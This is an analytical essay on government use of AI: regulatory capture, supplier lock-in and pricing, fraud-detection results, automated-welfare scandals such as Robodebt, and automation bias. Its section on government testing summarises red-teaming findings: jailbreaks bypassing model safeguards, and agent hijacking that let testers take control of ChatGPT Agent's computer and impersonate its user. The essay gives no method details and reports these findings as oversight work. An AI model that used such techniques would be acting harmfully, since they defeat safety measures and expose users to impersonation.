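The last two works use the danger of capture to argue against hasty legislation and a central AI regulator, respectively. Dickens, by contrast, wants more regulation and worries about government use of AI. Capture through expertise only partly supports his worry, because a regulator without technical staff would depend on the companies' knowledge even if the government bought nothing from them. Buying their products adds regular contact and goodwill, but the shortage of technical staff seems to be the main cause of this kind of capture.

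### What changes when a government buys from several firms

Agencies have much less fear of losing a service when a restriction affects only one company, because they can switch to another. Extra suppliers don't help when a restriction covers the technology as a whole, because agencies still depend on the technology. Having more suppliers could even increase that dependence, because agencies may hand over more work once they trust that some supplier will always be available.

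Adding suppliers weakens the companies' bargaining power most, because a company that threatened to leave would mostly be offering its business to its rivals. The companies could still lobby together against a rule they all dislike, but a joint threat to withdraw would be hard to sustain, since each would gain by staying when the others left. Stigler conjectured that a more concentrated industry can spend more on campaigns for favourable laws. Adding suppliers may therefore weaken lobbying slightly, though a handful of AI companies is still a concentrated industry.

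Rivalry between AI companies has a mixed effect on the government's access to expertise. Officials who doubt OpenAI's claims about its model can ask Google's engineers, who have a strong incentive to point out weaknesses. Rivalry helps much less when the companies share an interest. For example, OpenAI and Google may both advise the government against limiting the size of new models.

### Vaintrob's replies about skill and suppliers

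Vaintrob thinks reliance is especially likely to weaken oversight of AI companies if the government automates critical work and a few companies dominate the market. In reply to Dickens, she argued that companies' undue influence and the government's unwillingness to regulate would be much worse if the government had no in-house expertise or only one supplier. With skilled staff and enough money, a government could build or maintain some systems itself.

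This answers the worry about bargaining power well, but only partly answers the worry about expertise. Dickens doubted that hiring technical staff would help, because he thinks people such as machine-learning engineers tend to oppose regulation and favour faster AI development. He gave no figures, but his concern fits the idea of intellectual capture, since an official can share an industry's outlook without owing it any favours. Vaintrob replied that without such people, agencies would depend even more on outsiders to test models and judge policies. She seems right about testing, which needs technical skill whatever the tester's politics. Other officials could decide how much risk to accept.

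Her replies do not remove the fear of losing a service. A government could have excellent engineers and four suppliers and still be unable to pay benefits on time if it suspended AI. Skilled teams might make this worse by automating more of the work. Her article recommends that agencies have backup systems and qualified staff ready to take over. She intended this for system failures, but it is also the best answer to the fear of losing a service. An agency that can work without AI for six months has less to fear from a law that suspends AI for that long. But it would have to keep paying people to practise work that AI normally does, and those salaries are an obvious target for cuts when budgets are tight.

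Vaintrob and Dickens also make different comparisons. She compares adoption by a skilled government with adoption by an unskilled one, while he compares more adoption with less. A few specialist teams could give a government the skill without much of the dependency. Vaintrob said only that people should be quite uncertain about whether adoption would make officials more or less willing to regulate.

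Her proposal to separate the incentives of officials who buy AI from those of officials who regulate it would help with some of this. In a related argument, Stigler thought it was useless to preach to the commissioners who regulated railways, and that they would change only if their rewards no longer depended on serving the railways. But separating the incentives of AI buyers and regulators has limits, because both may answer to the same president or prime minister, who would take the blame if a public service stopped.

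### Does government spending speed up AI development?

Dickens also objected that government contracts increase AI companies' revenue, which would bring very capable AI sooner and leave less time to prepare for it. Vaintrob accepted in her article that more government use would probably increase investment in AI, but she replied to Dickens that this wasn't a major factor because private demand dominates.

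Anthropic's known federal contracts are small compared with its revenue, which supports her argument. *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, an analysis for Congress by Harris and Cho, compares the two. In July 2025, the Pentagon agreed to pay the company up to $200 million. The only Anthropic contract on the government's public spending website was a State Department award of $18,960. In February 2026, Anthropic stated that its run-rate revenue, an annual estimate based on current sales, had reached $14 billion. Even if the Pentagon had spent the full $200 million in one year, that would have been 1.4% of the total. By May the run rate had passed $47 billion, which reduces the share to 0.4%. Most of this growth came after President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products.

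These figures cover only direct sales by one company. A government can also influence what its contractors buy, and Harris and Cho cite early reports that some defence contractors stopped using Anthropic's models after the Pentagon acted against it. Anthropic said the government's actions were harming it "irreparably", though it was suing at the time and had a clear reason to say so. Government money matters more when a technology has few private buyers. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, traces the internet to a Cold War military project and credits federal research spending and tax relief with helping the later computing boom. AI companies have a very large private market, so another government contract probably makes much less difference to them.

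Government use could speed up AI development more through rivalry between countries. Vaintrob warns that other countries may see American adoption as a threat and accelerate their own, possibly with less care. This effect depends more on how a government uses AI than on how much it spends. A cheap system for choosing military targets could alarm China more than an expensive contract for AI office assistants, so the small size of the Pentagon's contracts is little reassurance.

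### A state that no longer needs its citizens

Dickens's argument concerns officials who don't want to lose a useful tool. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a larger change, in which the state stops needing most of its people. They argue that states serve their citizens partly because of elections and other formal controls, and partly because states need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. The need for skilled workers and motivated armies gave governments a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs people to run the security services, and those people can refuse orders.

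AI could weaken this second source of influence even if elections continue. If AI systems do most work, taxes on their profits could replace taxes on wages. If they also do much of the work of the police and army, fewer people will be in a position to refuse an order, and the state may be able to predict and stop protests before they have much effect. AI could also write and interpret laws so complicated that citizens need AI to understand them. Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to move in this direction because they compete with other states, want cheaper administration, and may prefer AI systems to human officials, who sometimes challenge their authority.

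Tax revenue gives a government another reason not to restrict AI. Suppose a state raises £1,000 billion a year, of which £50 billion comes from taxes on AI profits. A safety law that cut those profits by a fifth would cost it £10 billion. If taxes on AI profits later provided £600 billion of the total, the same law would cost £120 billion. The finance ministry might then oppose the law even if its own staff never used AI.

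Public-sector adoption is only one part of this argument. The tax base could shift even if a government refused to use AI, because private companies could still replace their workers with it. The government's own use matters more in policing, the army and administration, where AI would replace people who can currently object or refuse.

Kulveit and colleagues also warn that solving one problem can make another worse. If people lose their jobs, the state could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. Citizens would then depend on the state for money, while the state would no longer depend on them. *Position* (2026) recommends that governments pass taxes on AI before they lose their incentive to look after their people. Such taxes might protect citizens for a while, but they would also give the state a larger financial interest in the continued use of AI.

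The main historical comparison is with rentier states, which live on income from oil or another resource rather than on taxes from their citizens. The Intelligence Curse, an essay by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, makes the same comparison and argues that such states do worse than countries with more varied economies at improving ordinary people's living standards. *Position* claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman. Many citizens of those two countries live comfortably but have little political power, which fits the theory better. Norway is a counterexample, since it was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one. A country's institutions when the new income arrives may therefore matter a great deal.

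Jedlička argues that this scenario and others like it are too deterministic because they include feedback that makes the danger worse but leave out feedback that would slow it, such as political movements and conflict. People might also react to what they expect AI to do, long before it can. In one small sign of this, OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon led some users to uninstall ChatGPT, according to Harris and Cho.

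Jedlička's criticism is partly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who ask whether people would notice the change and stop it. They answer that companies could use their growing wealth to influence the state and public opinion, which would make resistance harder. This explains why resistance might fail but doesn't establish that it would. Jedlička is most convincing about the near future, while governments still need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. A strike would put much less pressure on a government if AI could do the strikers' jobs.

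## Whether AI has improved public oversight in practice

Governments have used AI to look for fraud for several years, and this is the use whose benefits they most often quantify. The figures are large, but they usually come from the agencies that run the systems, and they cover only the money that staff caught, without showing how much the government still lost.

### Fraud detection at the US Treasury

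The US Treasury sends out about 1.4 billion payments a year, worth more than $6.9 trillion. Since the start of fiscal year 2023, it has used machine learning, a type of AI that finds statistical patterns in past cases, to identify suspicious cheques in close to real time, so staff can ask the bank for the money back sooner. According to the Treasury's *Treasury Announces Enhanced Fraud Detection Process Using AI Recovers $375M*, this recovered over $375 million in the first year. Treasury official Miskell (2026) told Congress in *Statement of Renata Miskell* that the department had prevented and recovered over $1.9 billion in cheque fraud in fiscal years 2024 and 2025 combined. The Treasury had already claimed $1 billion for 2024, which leaves about $900 million for 2025, so the gains seem to have levelled off after the second year.

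These figures begin with the year the Treasury introduced the system, so they don't show how much it would have recovered without AI. The Treasury also said cheque fraud had risen by 385% nationwide since the pandemic, so the old methods would probably have caught more too.

Discussions of AI in government often cite the more than $4 billion in fraud and improper payments that the Treasury prevented and recovered in fiscal 2024, up from $652.7 million the year before. (Improper payments include honest mistakes as well as fraud.) Government Executive's *AI tools helped Treasury recover billions in fraud and improper payments* (2024) attributes $1 billion of this to machine learning on cheques, $2.5 billion to "identifying and prioritizing high-risk transactions", $500 million to risk-based screening and $180 million to changes to the payment schedule. AI may have contributed to some of the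 other three categories, but the Treasury declined to give details because of "the nature of the schemes".

The $652.7 million baseline is also unclear. The Treasury said it included $154.9 million in prevented payments and $346.2 million in recovered ones, which add up to only $501.1 million. The Service to America Medals, an awards programme for federal employees, puts the 2024 total at $7 billion instead of $4 billion in *Renata Miskell, Linda Chero and the Payment Integrity Team*. The two totals may cover different periods or activities, but outsiders can't check either without knowing how it was calculated.

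Simpler tools have also found very large sums. *Fraud and Improper Payments* (Thomas, 2026), by the chief scientist of Congress's Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes how the Small Business Administration screened its early pandemic loans with a tool that looked for fixed warning signs, "not using AI". The tool identified $4.7 billion in loans that had gone to ineligible borrowers or been used for unauthorised purposes. This figure covers money the agency traced rather than recovered, so it isn't directly comparable with the Treasury's recoveries.

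Access to data may matter more than the choice of software. The Treasury's Do Not Pay service lets agencies check whether a payee is dead or ineligible. In fiscal 2024 only 4% of federal programmes had completed the legal steps needed to use all its databases, and adding a new database could take a year or more. Miskell says the Treasury has tested 19 further datasets that could prevent about $28 billion in improper payments. That projection is many times the amount the cheque system has recovered.

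### Fraud detection in Britain

*UK says ‘high-tech push’ saved over €550 million in public fraud* (Min, 2025) reports that British anti-fraud teams reclaimed about £480 million in the year to April 2025, up from £373 million the year before. Min also reports that the government was only then about to roll out a new AI tool, so most of the £480 million must have come from other work, although the headline of TechRadar's *UK government says a new AI tool helped it recover* links the money to the tool.

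The Public Sector Fraud Authority's *Fraud Risk Assessment (FRA) Accelerator* describes a tool that suggests how someone might exploit a planned grant scheme, based on documents an official uploads. It doesn't look for fraudsters, but in early tests it reduced the time needed to identify risks by up to 80%. This saves staff time and could prevent fraud if officials then redesign the scheme, though nobody has yet shown how much fraud it prevents. The tool also runs on OpenAI's models, so the authority now depends on an AI company for part of its work protecting public money.

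Older methods produced some of the savings. The UK government says councils matched data from different records to stop over 37,000 false claims, worth £36 million, for a tax discount for people who live alone. Around £186 million of the £480 million related to fraud from the Covid period, and those recoveries will eventually run out.

The Public Sector Fraud Authority's later annual report for 2024–25 (2026) gives a lower figure of £329 million of taxpayers' money protected and recovered. The earlier announcement said that most, but not all, of the £480 million was taxpayers' money, which may explain part of the difference. Neither total isolates the effect of AI.

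The National Audit Office's *Using data analytics to tackle fraud and error* (2025) is cautiously positive. It says analytics could "in theory" bring quick returns without wider government reform, provided agencies have good data and can link it.

### Catching more fraud and losing less money

Medicare, the US health programme for elderly and disabled people, shows that claimed savings can far exceed the money recovered. Its administrators use data analysis to find odd billing patterns, such as a sudden jump in claims from one supplier. They estimate they prevented $11.9 billion in potentially fraudulent payments from fiscal 2022 to 2024. According to GAO's *Medicare* (2026), about $10.5 billion of this, or 89%, is a projection of what suspended or expelled providers would otherwise have received. The administrators recovered only $652 million in overpayments.

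Such projections depend on a guess about what would have happened otherwise, though they are reasonable in principle because stopping a fraud early is better than chasing the money later. If Medicare expels a supplier that bills $1 million a month, the saving is $12 million if the supplier would have continued for a year, but only $2 million if it would have disappeared after two months. The saving is smaller still if the same people return under another company's name. GAO adds that no reliable estimate of total Medicare fraud exists, so nobody can say what share the system catches. Medicare's more recent claims have the same weakness. Brandt (2026) told Congress that it had suspended $5.7 billion in "suspected" fraudulent payments in 2025.

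In the best single case, 15 suppliers allegedly billed Medicare more than $4 billion in 2023 and 2024 for urinary catheters that they never supplied. Medicare's administrators used software to spot the pattern and suspended payment, and they say that they stopped over 99% of the money. But until December 2025 they did not share such suspensions with the private insurers and state programmes that cover patients' remaining costs, and some of these kept paying. Insurers' representatives estimated that private plans may have paid tens of millions of dollars.

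Counting successful flags also leaves out the people flagged by mistake. Suppose an agency screens a million payments, of which 10,000 are fraudulent. Its system catches 80% of the fraud and wrongly flags 2% of the honest payments. It will flag 8,000 fraudulent payments and 19,800 honest ones, so 71% of its flags will be wrong. Whether the system does more good than harm depends partly on what happens to the people whose honest payments were flagged. The harm is small if an official rings them the next day, but it may be severe if the agency stops their benefits for three months. Thomas warns that false alarms can delay or deny payments to people entitled to them, and that staff may spend more time correcting the AI's mistakes than it saves them.

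A fall in total losses would be better evidence, but there is no sign of one yet. GAO estimates that fraud costs the federal government between $233 billion and $521 billion a year, so the Treasury's cheque system recovers or prevents the equivalent of roughly 0.2% to 0.4% of that. GAO's *Payment Integrity* (2026) reports that estimated improper payments rose by $24 billion in fiscal 2025 to about $186 billion. The increase doesn't show that the AI failed, because the total might have risen further without it, and the estimate leaves out some large programmes. I would read these numbers differently if any agency had compared similar programmes with and without AI, but none of the claims above rests on such a comparison.

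### Financial supervisors, auditors and legislatures

Financial supervisors have published less about results. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority made firms change or withdraw 8,582 advertisements and other promotions in 2022, up from 573 in 2021, and gave better digital tools as one reason for the increase. The extra interventions may well have protected some savers, but these figures don't show how many people avoided a bad investment.

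The US Securities and Exchange Commission has used data analysis to look for companies that adjust their accounts to meet profit forecasts. The first two resulting cases, in September 2020, ended with penalties of $5 million and $1.5 million. Penalties are better evidence than flags from the analysis, since investigators had to establish what the companies did, but they don't show whether other companies became more honest.

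Auditors and legislatures matter more for oversight of government, but AI has contributed little to their measured results. GAO compared the records of a health insurance tax credit with a list of deaths. Its preliminary analysis found over 58,000 recipients on the list, about 0.4% of the total, including 7,000 whose recorded death came before they enrolled. The comparison exposed a weakness in how an agency checks applicants, but GAO needed only the two lists and a way to match them.

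Brazil's federal audit court uses software called Alice to read new public tenders and alert auditors to possible irregularities, so they can question a purchase before the government has paid for it. Staff in the US House of Representatives have a tool that uses language processing to show how a bill would change existing law. Both tools let a small staff read more. But nobody seems to have measured whether legislators with such tools catch more mistakes by the executive, and Caputo's hopes for AI and accountability depend on their doing so.

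### What government testers found in frontier models

Testing frontier models is the most direct way for a government to oversee AI companies. In November 2023, Britain launched a testing body now called the AI Security Institute (AISI), and hired researchers from companies such as Google DeepMind and OpenAI. In May 2024, AISI published test results for five unnamed models. All five were highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to bypass a model's safety rules.

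AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, later tested models together. In November 2024 they reported on their pre-release tests of a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They gave it tasks in biology, hacking and software development, and tried to bypass its safeguards. Known jailbreaks usually worked, so the model answered questions it should have refused.

CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate a computer for its user, shows more clearly what skilled testers add. According to OpenAI's September 2025 account, CAISI found two new security flaws. OpenAI's engineers at first thought the product's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. But CAISI's staff combined them with a method of hijacking the AI agent, which let them take control of the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. The attack worked about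 half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

This took people who understood both ordinary computer security and the odd ways AI agents fail. In the same period, AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in the safeguards meant to stop its products helping with biological weapons. These are better results than a count of flags, because a company changed its product in response. OpenAI had reason to present the cooperation favourably, but little reason to exaggerate its own flaws.

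None of this required wide adoption of AI elsewhere in government. AISI published its first results four months before the British government began its first large trial of an AI assistant, which gave Microsoft's Copilot to 20,000 officials. The testers did use AI heavily, running models through thousands of tasks and having other models grade some of the answers.

The testers also needed access to the models, which OpenAI and Anthropic gave voluntarily, sometimes including versions without the usual safeguards. Neither body had the power to stop a release. CAISI could test the Chinese company DeepSeek's models without permission because anyone can download them. In September 2025, it reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models in the test. The US government had an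 interest in finding Chinese models unsafe, so it would be useful for independent researchers to repeat the DeepSeek tests, which they can do because the models are public.

### Robodebt, the Dutch benefits scandal and MiDAS

Governments have also used automation to wrongly accuse large numbers of people. From 2015 to 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme used automation, but not AI, to look for welfare recipients who had under-reported their earnings. It divided each person's annual income from tax records by 26 and compared the result with what the person had reported for each fortnight.

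Averaging yearly income misstates fortnightly income whenever someone's earnings vary. Suppose a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then earns nothing and claims benefits for the other half. She correctly reports zero income while on benefits. But her yearly income of A$13,000 averages A$500 a fortnight, so the system treats her as having failed to report A$500 each time she claimed. Officials had previously used averages mainly as a reason to investigate further. Under the new system, the government sent people letters and left them to prove the figures wrong, perhaps with payslips from years before. The number of these interventions rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week.

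A federal court later found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it. A royal commission called the scheme "neither fair nor legal" in 2023. Better software would have been of limited help, because the government had no legal right to raise debts based on averages.

AI was only one part of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. From 2013 the tax authority used a risk model that learned from past cases to score applications for childcare benefit. One of the factors was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Officials reviewed high-scoring applications but received no explanation of the scores. The Dutch data protection authority later found the use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory, and fined the tax authority €2.75 million in 2021.

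Officials and repayment rules caused much of the harm after that. If a parent had received €10,000 and couldn't prove she had paid her own €500 contribution, the authority could demand all of it back. Courts accepted this strict reading of the law for years. Officials also treated many families as deliberate fraudsters on weak evidence and refused them ordinary repayment plans. Tens of thousands of parents suffered, and some lost their homes. An accurate model would have prevented many of the initial accusations, but a fair repayment rule would have limited the harm even if the model was bad.

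Michigan's MiDAS system, which mostly followed programmed rules, decided cases of suspected unemployment fraud between October 2013 and August 2015. When an employer's records and a worker's claim disagreed, the system sent the worker a questionnaire, often through an online account they no longer used. If they didn't answer within ten days, it could record fraud automatically. The state then demanded the money back with a penalty of up to four times the amount, and could collect from wages and tax refunds.

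The state later reviewed these cases and found that about 85% of the 40,195 fraud findings the system had made alone were wrong, compared with about 44% of the 22,589 findings in which staff had played some part. Human involvement seems to have helped, although staff may also have handled different kinds of case. Either way, staff were a poor safeguard if 44% of the fraud findings they were involved in were wrong.

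Only the Dutch case clearly involved a system that learned from data. All the cases are still useful warnings about AI, because each agency automated accusations faster than it could hear appeals, and then put the burden of proof on people with little money or legal help. Modern AI could make fewer mistakes than Robodebt's arithmetic, but those mistakes could be harder to find. A lawyer can explain to a judge why dividing by 26 is unfair, but she may struggle to explain why a model gave her client a score of 0.83.

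### Do officials correct the machine?

Governments often promise that an official will review an AI system's recommendations. Whether this works depends partly on automation bias, the tendency to defer too readily to automated advice, and experiments have had mixed results.

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc published three experiments from the Netherlands in 2023. Participants made a hypothetical decision about teachers' contracts after seeing a prediction of a teacher's performance. The researchers told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. The first experiment had 605 participants, the second had 904, and the third had 1,345, all civil servants. In none of them did participants follow the algorithm more than the expert. In the second experiment, participants were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype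 about the teacher's ethnic group, whether it came from an algorithm or a person. The civil servants showed no clear sign of doing this. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the childcare scandal, which was then in the news, had made the civil servants more careful.

These results offer limited reassurance. The experiments tested whether people trust an algorithm more than an expert, and someone could trust both far too much. The participants also made a single decision in a survey, whereas an official may be deciding the 60th case of the day after agreeing with the system on the first 59.

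Later work suggests that people's existing opinions strongly affect whether they follow an AI's advice. Friso Selten, Marcel Robeer and Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen gave Dutch police officers recommendations from a realistic mock policing system. The officers tended to follow a recommendation when it agreed with their own judgement, and explanations of the AI's reasoning did not increase their trust. This is better than following every recommendation, but a reviewer who accepts only what he already believes won't correct an error that he and the AI both make.

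Knowing a little about AI may not make people much better at overseeing it. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from an AI system or a person. People with the least knowledge of AI were slightly wary of it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too readily, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew the most. The finding is evidence against the idea that giving officials chatbots is enough to make them good supervisors of AI, though the participants were members of the public and trained officials may behave differently.

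Ben Green, a scholar of technology and public policy, argues that human review of government algorithms often makes people feel safer than they are. In a 2022 article, he examined 41 policies that call for such review. He concluded from earlier research that people mostly can't do what these policies expect. They struggle to judge when an algorithm is wrong, and sometimes override it when it is right. The promise of review can do harm, because it lets an agency use a flawed system and blame the front-line official when something goes wrong. Green wants agencies to have to justify using an algorithm at all, and show evidence that the proposed human oversight works, before they use it.

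In a counterexample from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff at a child welfare hotline used a tool that scored the risk to a child, and for a time a technical fault produced wrong scores. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova studied the records and found that staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. Staff had the authority to disagree with the tool, and they had much more information about each case than a Dutch tax official who saw only a risk score.

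Green's proposal fits both results because it requires an agency to test whether its reviewers catch errors. The agency could slip 100 cases with known mistakes into the workload and count how many the staff correct. If they catch only 15, the agency shouldn't call the review a safeguard. It would also need to give staff enough time. The German officials whom Schmitz and colleagues interviewed said that their coworkers outside digital units were already so busy that they saw supervising imperfect tools as another burden.

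### What suppliers tell the agencies that buy from them

An agency can also try to check a system before buying it. Hundreds of American state and local bodies use the AI FactSheet, a form with 23 open-ended questions for suppliers about their products. The GovAI Coalition, a group of public bodies that share tools for managing AI, created the form. Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure or Marketing?*, studied 39 completed forms and spent about 20 hours interviewing nine people from suppliers and ten from public bodies. Two researchers used a published scale to score each form from 1 to 3 on how much it disclosed.

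Agencies could often learn what a product was for, but they learned much less about how it was made. Sixteen of the 39 forms got the top score for intended use and its limits. For training data, seven forms had a full answer, 10 got the middle score and 22 got the lowest. One supplier said only that it had trained its model on "tens of thousands of images".

Reporting on performance was no better. Twenty-one forms contained no results, though 18 of these named a way of measuring performance. Some others gave a number that meant little, such as "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". A city trying to find out whether a chatbot will mislead residents about housing benefits can't tell from that figure what questions the company asked, who judged the answers or what happened in the other 10% of cases. No supplier reported a test on public data that the city could repeat.

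The interviews help explain why. Suppliers treated the form partly as an advertisement, since the coalition publishes many of the answers in a searchable list. They also worried that competitors would read their answers, and one described the company's methods as "our edge". Some suppliers didn't know the answer because they had built their product on a model from a company such as OpenAI and had no access to its training data. This last problem makes it harder for governments to oversee AI makers by buying AI, since the supplier a city questions may itself be only a customer of the company that made the model.

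Most of the officials and suppliers still found the form useful. It gave them a shared starting point, and a vague answer could prompt a better question. One agency official said a supplier answered more openly once it saw that the agency wasn't trying to catch it out. But Kuehnert and colleagues recommend that agencies also use audits, trials or their own tests rather than rely on the form for a technical assessment.

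The study is limited to suppliers that chose to fill in a voluntary form. Specialists scored the answers, so a typical purchasing officer might have learned even less from them. A legal duty to disclose, such as Caputo's dossier, or a contract with audit rights could produce fuller answers, but the agency would still need someone who can tell a good answer from a bad one. Brookings found that the US federal government had advertised only 160 full-time jobs explicitly requiring AI expertise since the start of 2025.

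### From payments to AI companies

Catching fraud and overseeing AI companies require mostly different skills. Fraud models are trained on thousands of past cases in which investigators found out who was cheating. There is no comparable record of frontier models helping to build biological weapons, so testers have to look for dangers that haven't happened yet, in a model that may differ a great deal from the last one.

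The government is also in a different position when it oversees AI companies than when it checks its own payments. The Treasury can stop a payment before making it, already holds much of the data, and can ask Congress for access to the rest. An AI company holds the model, knows more about it than the government does, and has so far decided for itself how much to show testers.

Fraud detection methods should carry over best to enforcing rules about large numbers of similar transactions. Matching chip sales against company registers is much like matching benefit claims against death records, and the same analysts could probably do both. The Treasury's experience also suggests that a lack of legal access to data can limit oversight more than a lack of AI, and the same is likely true of overseeing AI companies. A law that entitled CAISI to test every frontier model before release would probably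 improve oversight more than giving its staff a better model to test with.

Ordinary use of AI contributes least to oversight. British interviewees told Lyu and colleagues that council staff were using ChatGPT "secretly" and pasting confidential case notes into public AI tools. One interviewee reported more than a thousand users a month on a council's network. Despite all this use, these councils had not learned what the company did with the notes and had gained no way to find out.

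## What it takes for a government to leave an AI supplier

A customer that knows little about how a product works can still put pressure on its maker by threatening to leave. The British councils whose staff secretly use ChatGPT could ban it tomorrow, and the main effect would be slower paperwork. The threat is much weaker when an agency has built its work around one company's model, because the company can guess how difficult leaving would be.

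### Where switching costs arise

A benefits office could use one company's model to read medical letters, pick out the relevant facts and draft a decision for an official to check. If a rival offers an equally good model, switching might seem easy because both models accept instructions in plain English.

But the office's software sends letters to the model through an application programming interface (API), a set of commands that lets one program use another. The rival's API may use different commands and answer formats, so programmers have to rebuild the connections. If the office paid to fine-tune the old model (train it further on the office's own cases), it will probably have to pay again, because it usually can't take the fine-tuned model with it.

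Staff will also have spent months adjusting their prompts, the written instructions they give the model. The same instruction to flag unclear letters might lead one model to flag 5% of letters and another 40%. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) includes prompt collections among the things that make it costly to change provider, along with workflows, fine-tuning and the tools an organisation builds around a model.

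The office then has to test the new model. Even if both models misread 6% of letters, they may misread different ones, so officials who have learned that the old model confuses dates won't know what to look for in the new one. A careful agency also retests when its current supplier updates the model. These updates are frequent, so an agency that tests every one already has most of what it needs to test a rival's model.

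Security approval can take longer than any of this. US agencies approve cloud services through a programme called FedRAMP, and the Pentagon has further levels of approval for sensitive data. MeriTalk's *GSA Expands Claude OneGov Deal With 40% Token-Usage Discount* reports that Anthropic's Claude for Government became generally available with FedRAMP's "High" authorisation only on 30 September 2026. A government can reduce this delay by approving several suppliers before it needs them.

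Staff habits matter too, but probably less. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), one Pentagon official says team members must run their work through AI before bringing it in, partly because using AI is "a different skill". Much of that skill should carry over from one chatbot to another. Another official complained that GenAI.mil offers no API access and can't work inside an email inbox. These limits make the platform less useful, but also easier to replace, because less of the department's other software depends on it.

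An AI supplier is hardest to leave when its model is inside another vendor's product. The benefits office might buy its case-management system from a contractor that built it on an OpenAI model. The office would have no contract with OpenAI and might not know which model it was using. It would need the contractor's help to change the model, and the contractor might charge for the work or refuse.

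### Why a supplier might start with a very low price

Switching costs encourage companies to charge little at first and more later, a pattern economists call "invest then harvest". Burnat and Davidson trace it to work by Joseph Farrell and Carl Shapiro in 1988.

If two companies sell equally good models for $1 million a year, an agency using one might still have to spend $3 million to switch to the other. Over a three-year contract, its supplier could then charge almost $2 million a year before switching became worthwhile, earning up to $3 million extra. Because both companies know this in advance, each has a reason to offer discounts of up to $3 million to win the agency's business.

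If suppliers compete hard enough for the first contract, the initial discount could therefore offset the higher prices they charge later. But public agencies may judge this trade-off badly, since the officials who benefit from a free year may have left by the time prices rise. The supplier may also exploit the agency's dependence in ways other than price, such as making repairs more slowly, setting stricter usage limits or being less willing to let the agency test its model.

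### What happened to the near-free offers of 2025

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates single deals for the whole US government under its OneGov programme. MeriTalk's *GSA Expands OneGov Offerings With OpenAI’s ChatGPT* reports that a $1 deal with OpenAI in August 2025 gave each agency ChatGPT Enterprise for a year, with 60 days of unlimited use of advanced models. Google charged $0.47 per agency for Gemini. Reports differ on whether Anthropic charged $1 per agency or per user. GSA said agencies wanted to try the technology before committing to a long-term purchase.

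By May 2026, agencies had placed more than 120 orders under these offers, covering about 3.4 million staff, GSA's Birgit Smeltzer said in remarks reported by FedScoop's *GSA official on OneGov AI deals*. She said in August that prices would "eventually increase". Federal technology managers had anticipated this. In February, FedScoop's *GSA’s OneGov strategy won quick raves from federal IT leaders* reported that the near-zero prices had prompted debate about whether they would last.

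OpenAI's price rose first. From 1 October 2026, agencies pay half OpenAI's standard rate for each token (a short piece of text) they process. The deal runs until the end of 2028 and has no access fee or minimum spend, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*. An agency whose 5,000 staff each used $10 of tokens a month at the standard rate would pay $300,000 a year instead of $1. Because the discount is a percentage, agencies would also pay more if the standard rate went up.

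Anthropic first extended its $1 offer by a month (Will, 2026, *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month*). On 27 October it switched to charging for tokens as well, with a 40% discount and no minimum purchase. FedScoop's *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* describes agencies as contending with "dependency on promotional pricing". It also cites warnings from the analyst firms Gartner and Forrester that token bills are hard to predict, partly because a few heavy users can account for much of the cost.

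Google has not yet raised its price. In November, it extended the $0.47 offer for a second time, until 28 February 2027 (Will, 2026, *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*).

This looks like the start of "invest then harvest", but it isn't yet clear that the companies are exploiting lock-in. OpenAI and Anthropic still charge agencies less than their standard rates, and an agency that dislikes the new prices can use Gemini for almost nothing. The companies may also have ended the $1 offers because they were losing money on them. The best test would be to count the agencies that stopped using ChatGPT or Claude when the price rose, and those that wanted to leave but couldn't. GSA's published figures cover savings and the number of staff with access, but not these counts.

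The savings give some idea of the bill agencies could face without the discounts. GSA claims that the AI deals saved about $1.4 billion across 3.5 million employees, or $400 each. If this is the difference between the offer and the normal price, an agency with 5,000 staff would owe about $2 million for the same access at the normal price. Agencies might buy much less at that price.

According to The Vanguard USA's *GSA and Anthropic set 40% Claude discount under OneGov* (2026), Nextgov reported in October that the US health department intended to buy Claude models through a sole-source contract, which has no competing bids. An agency might do this because it is locked in, or because only one product suits a particular task.

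### How lock-in could lead to more harm

High prices waste public money, but Burnat and Davidson argue that lock-in can also make AI systems less safe. Their mathematical model has a supplier, an organisation that uses its AI system (here, a government agency) and a regulator that can penalise the supplier. The main symbols are:

- *θ*, the probability of harm if the supplier does nothing to prevent it
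- *e*, mitigation, which is how much the supplier reduces that probability
- *m*, monitoring, which is the effort the agency puts into finding faults
- *t*, auditability, which is how far the supplier opens its system to inspection
- *s*, the cost of switching to another supplier
- *δ*, the share of its losses that the agency could recover with good evidence if switching were free
- *λF*, the scale of the penalties that the regulator imposes when it has evidence
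- *Δ*, the extra pressure on the supplier from independent audits that it does not control

Recourse is what an agency can get by acting on evidence of a fault, for example through compensation or a credible threat to leave. The agency's effective recourse is δ/(1+s), where s is the cost of switching suppliers and δ is the recourse it would have if switching were free. If δ is 1, the agency has full recourse when switching is free, half when s is 1, and a tenth when s is 9.

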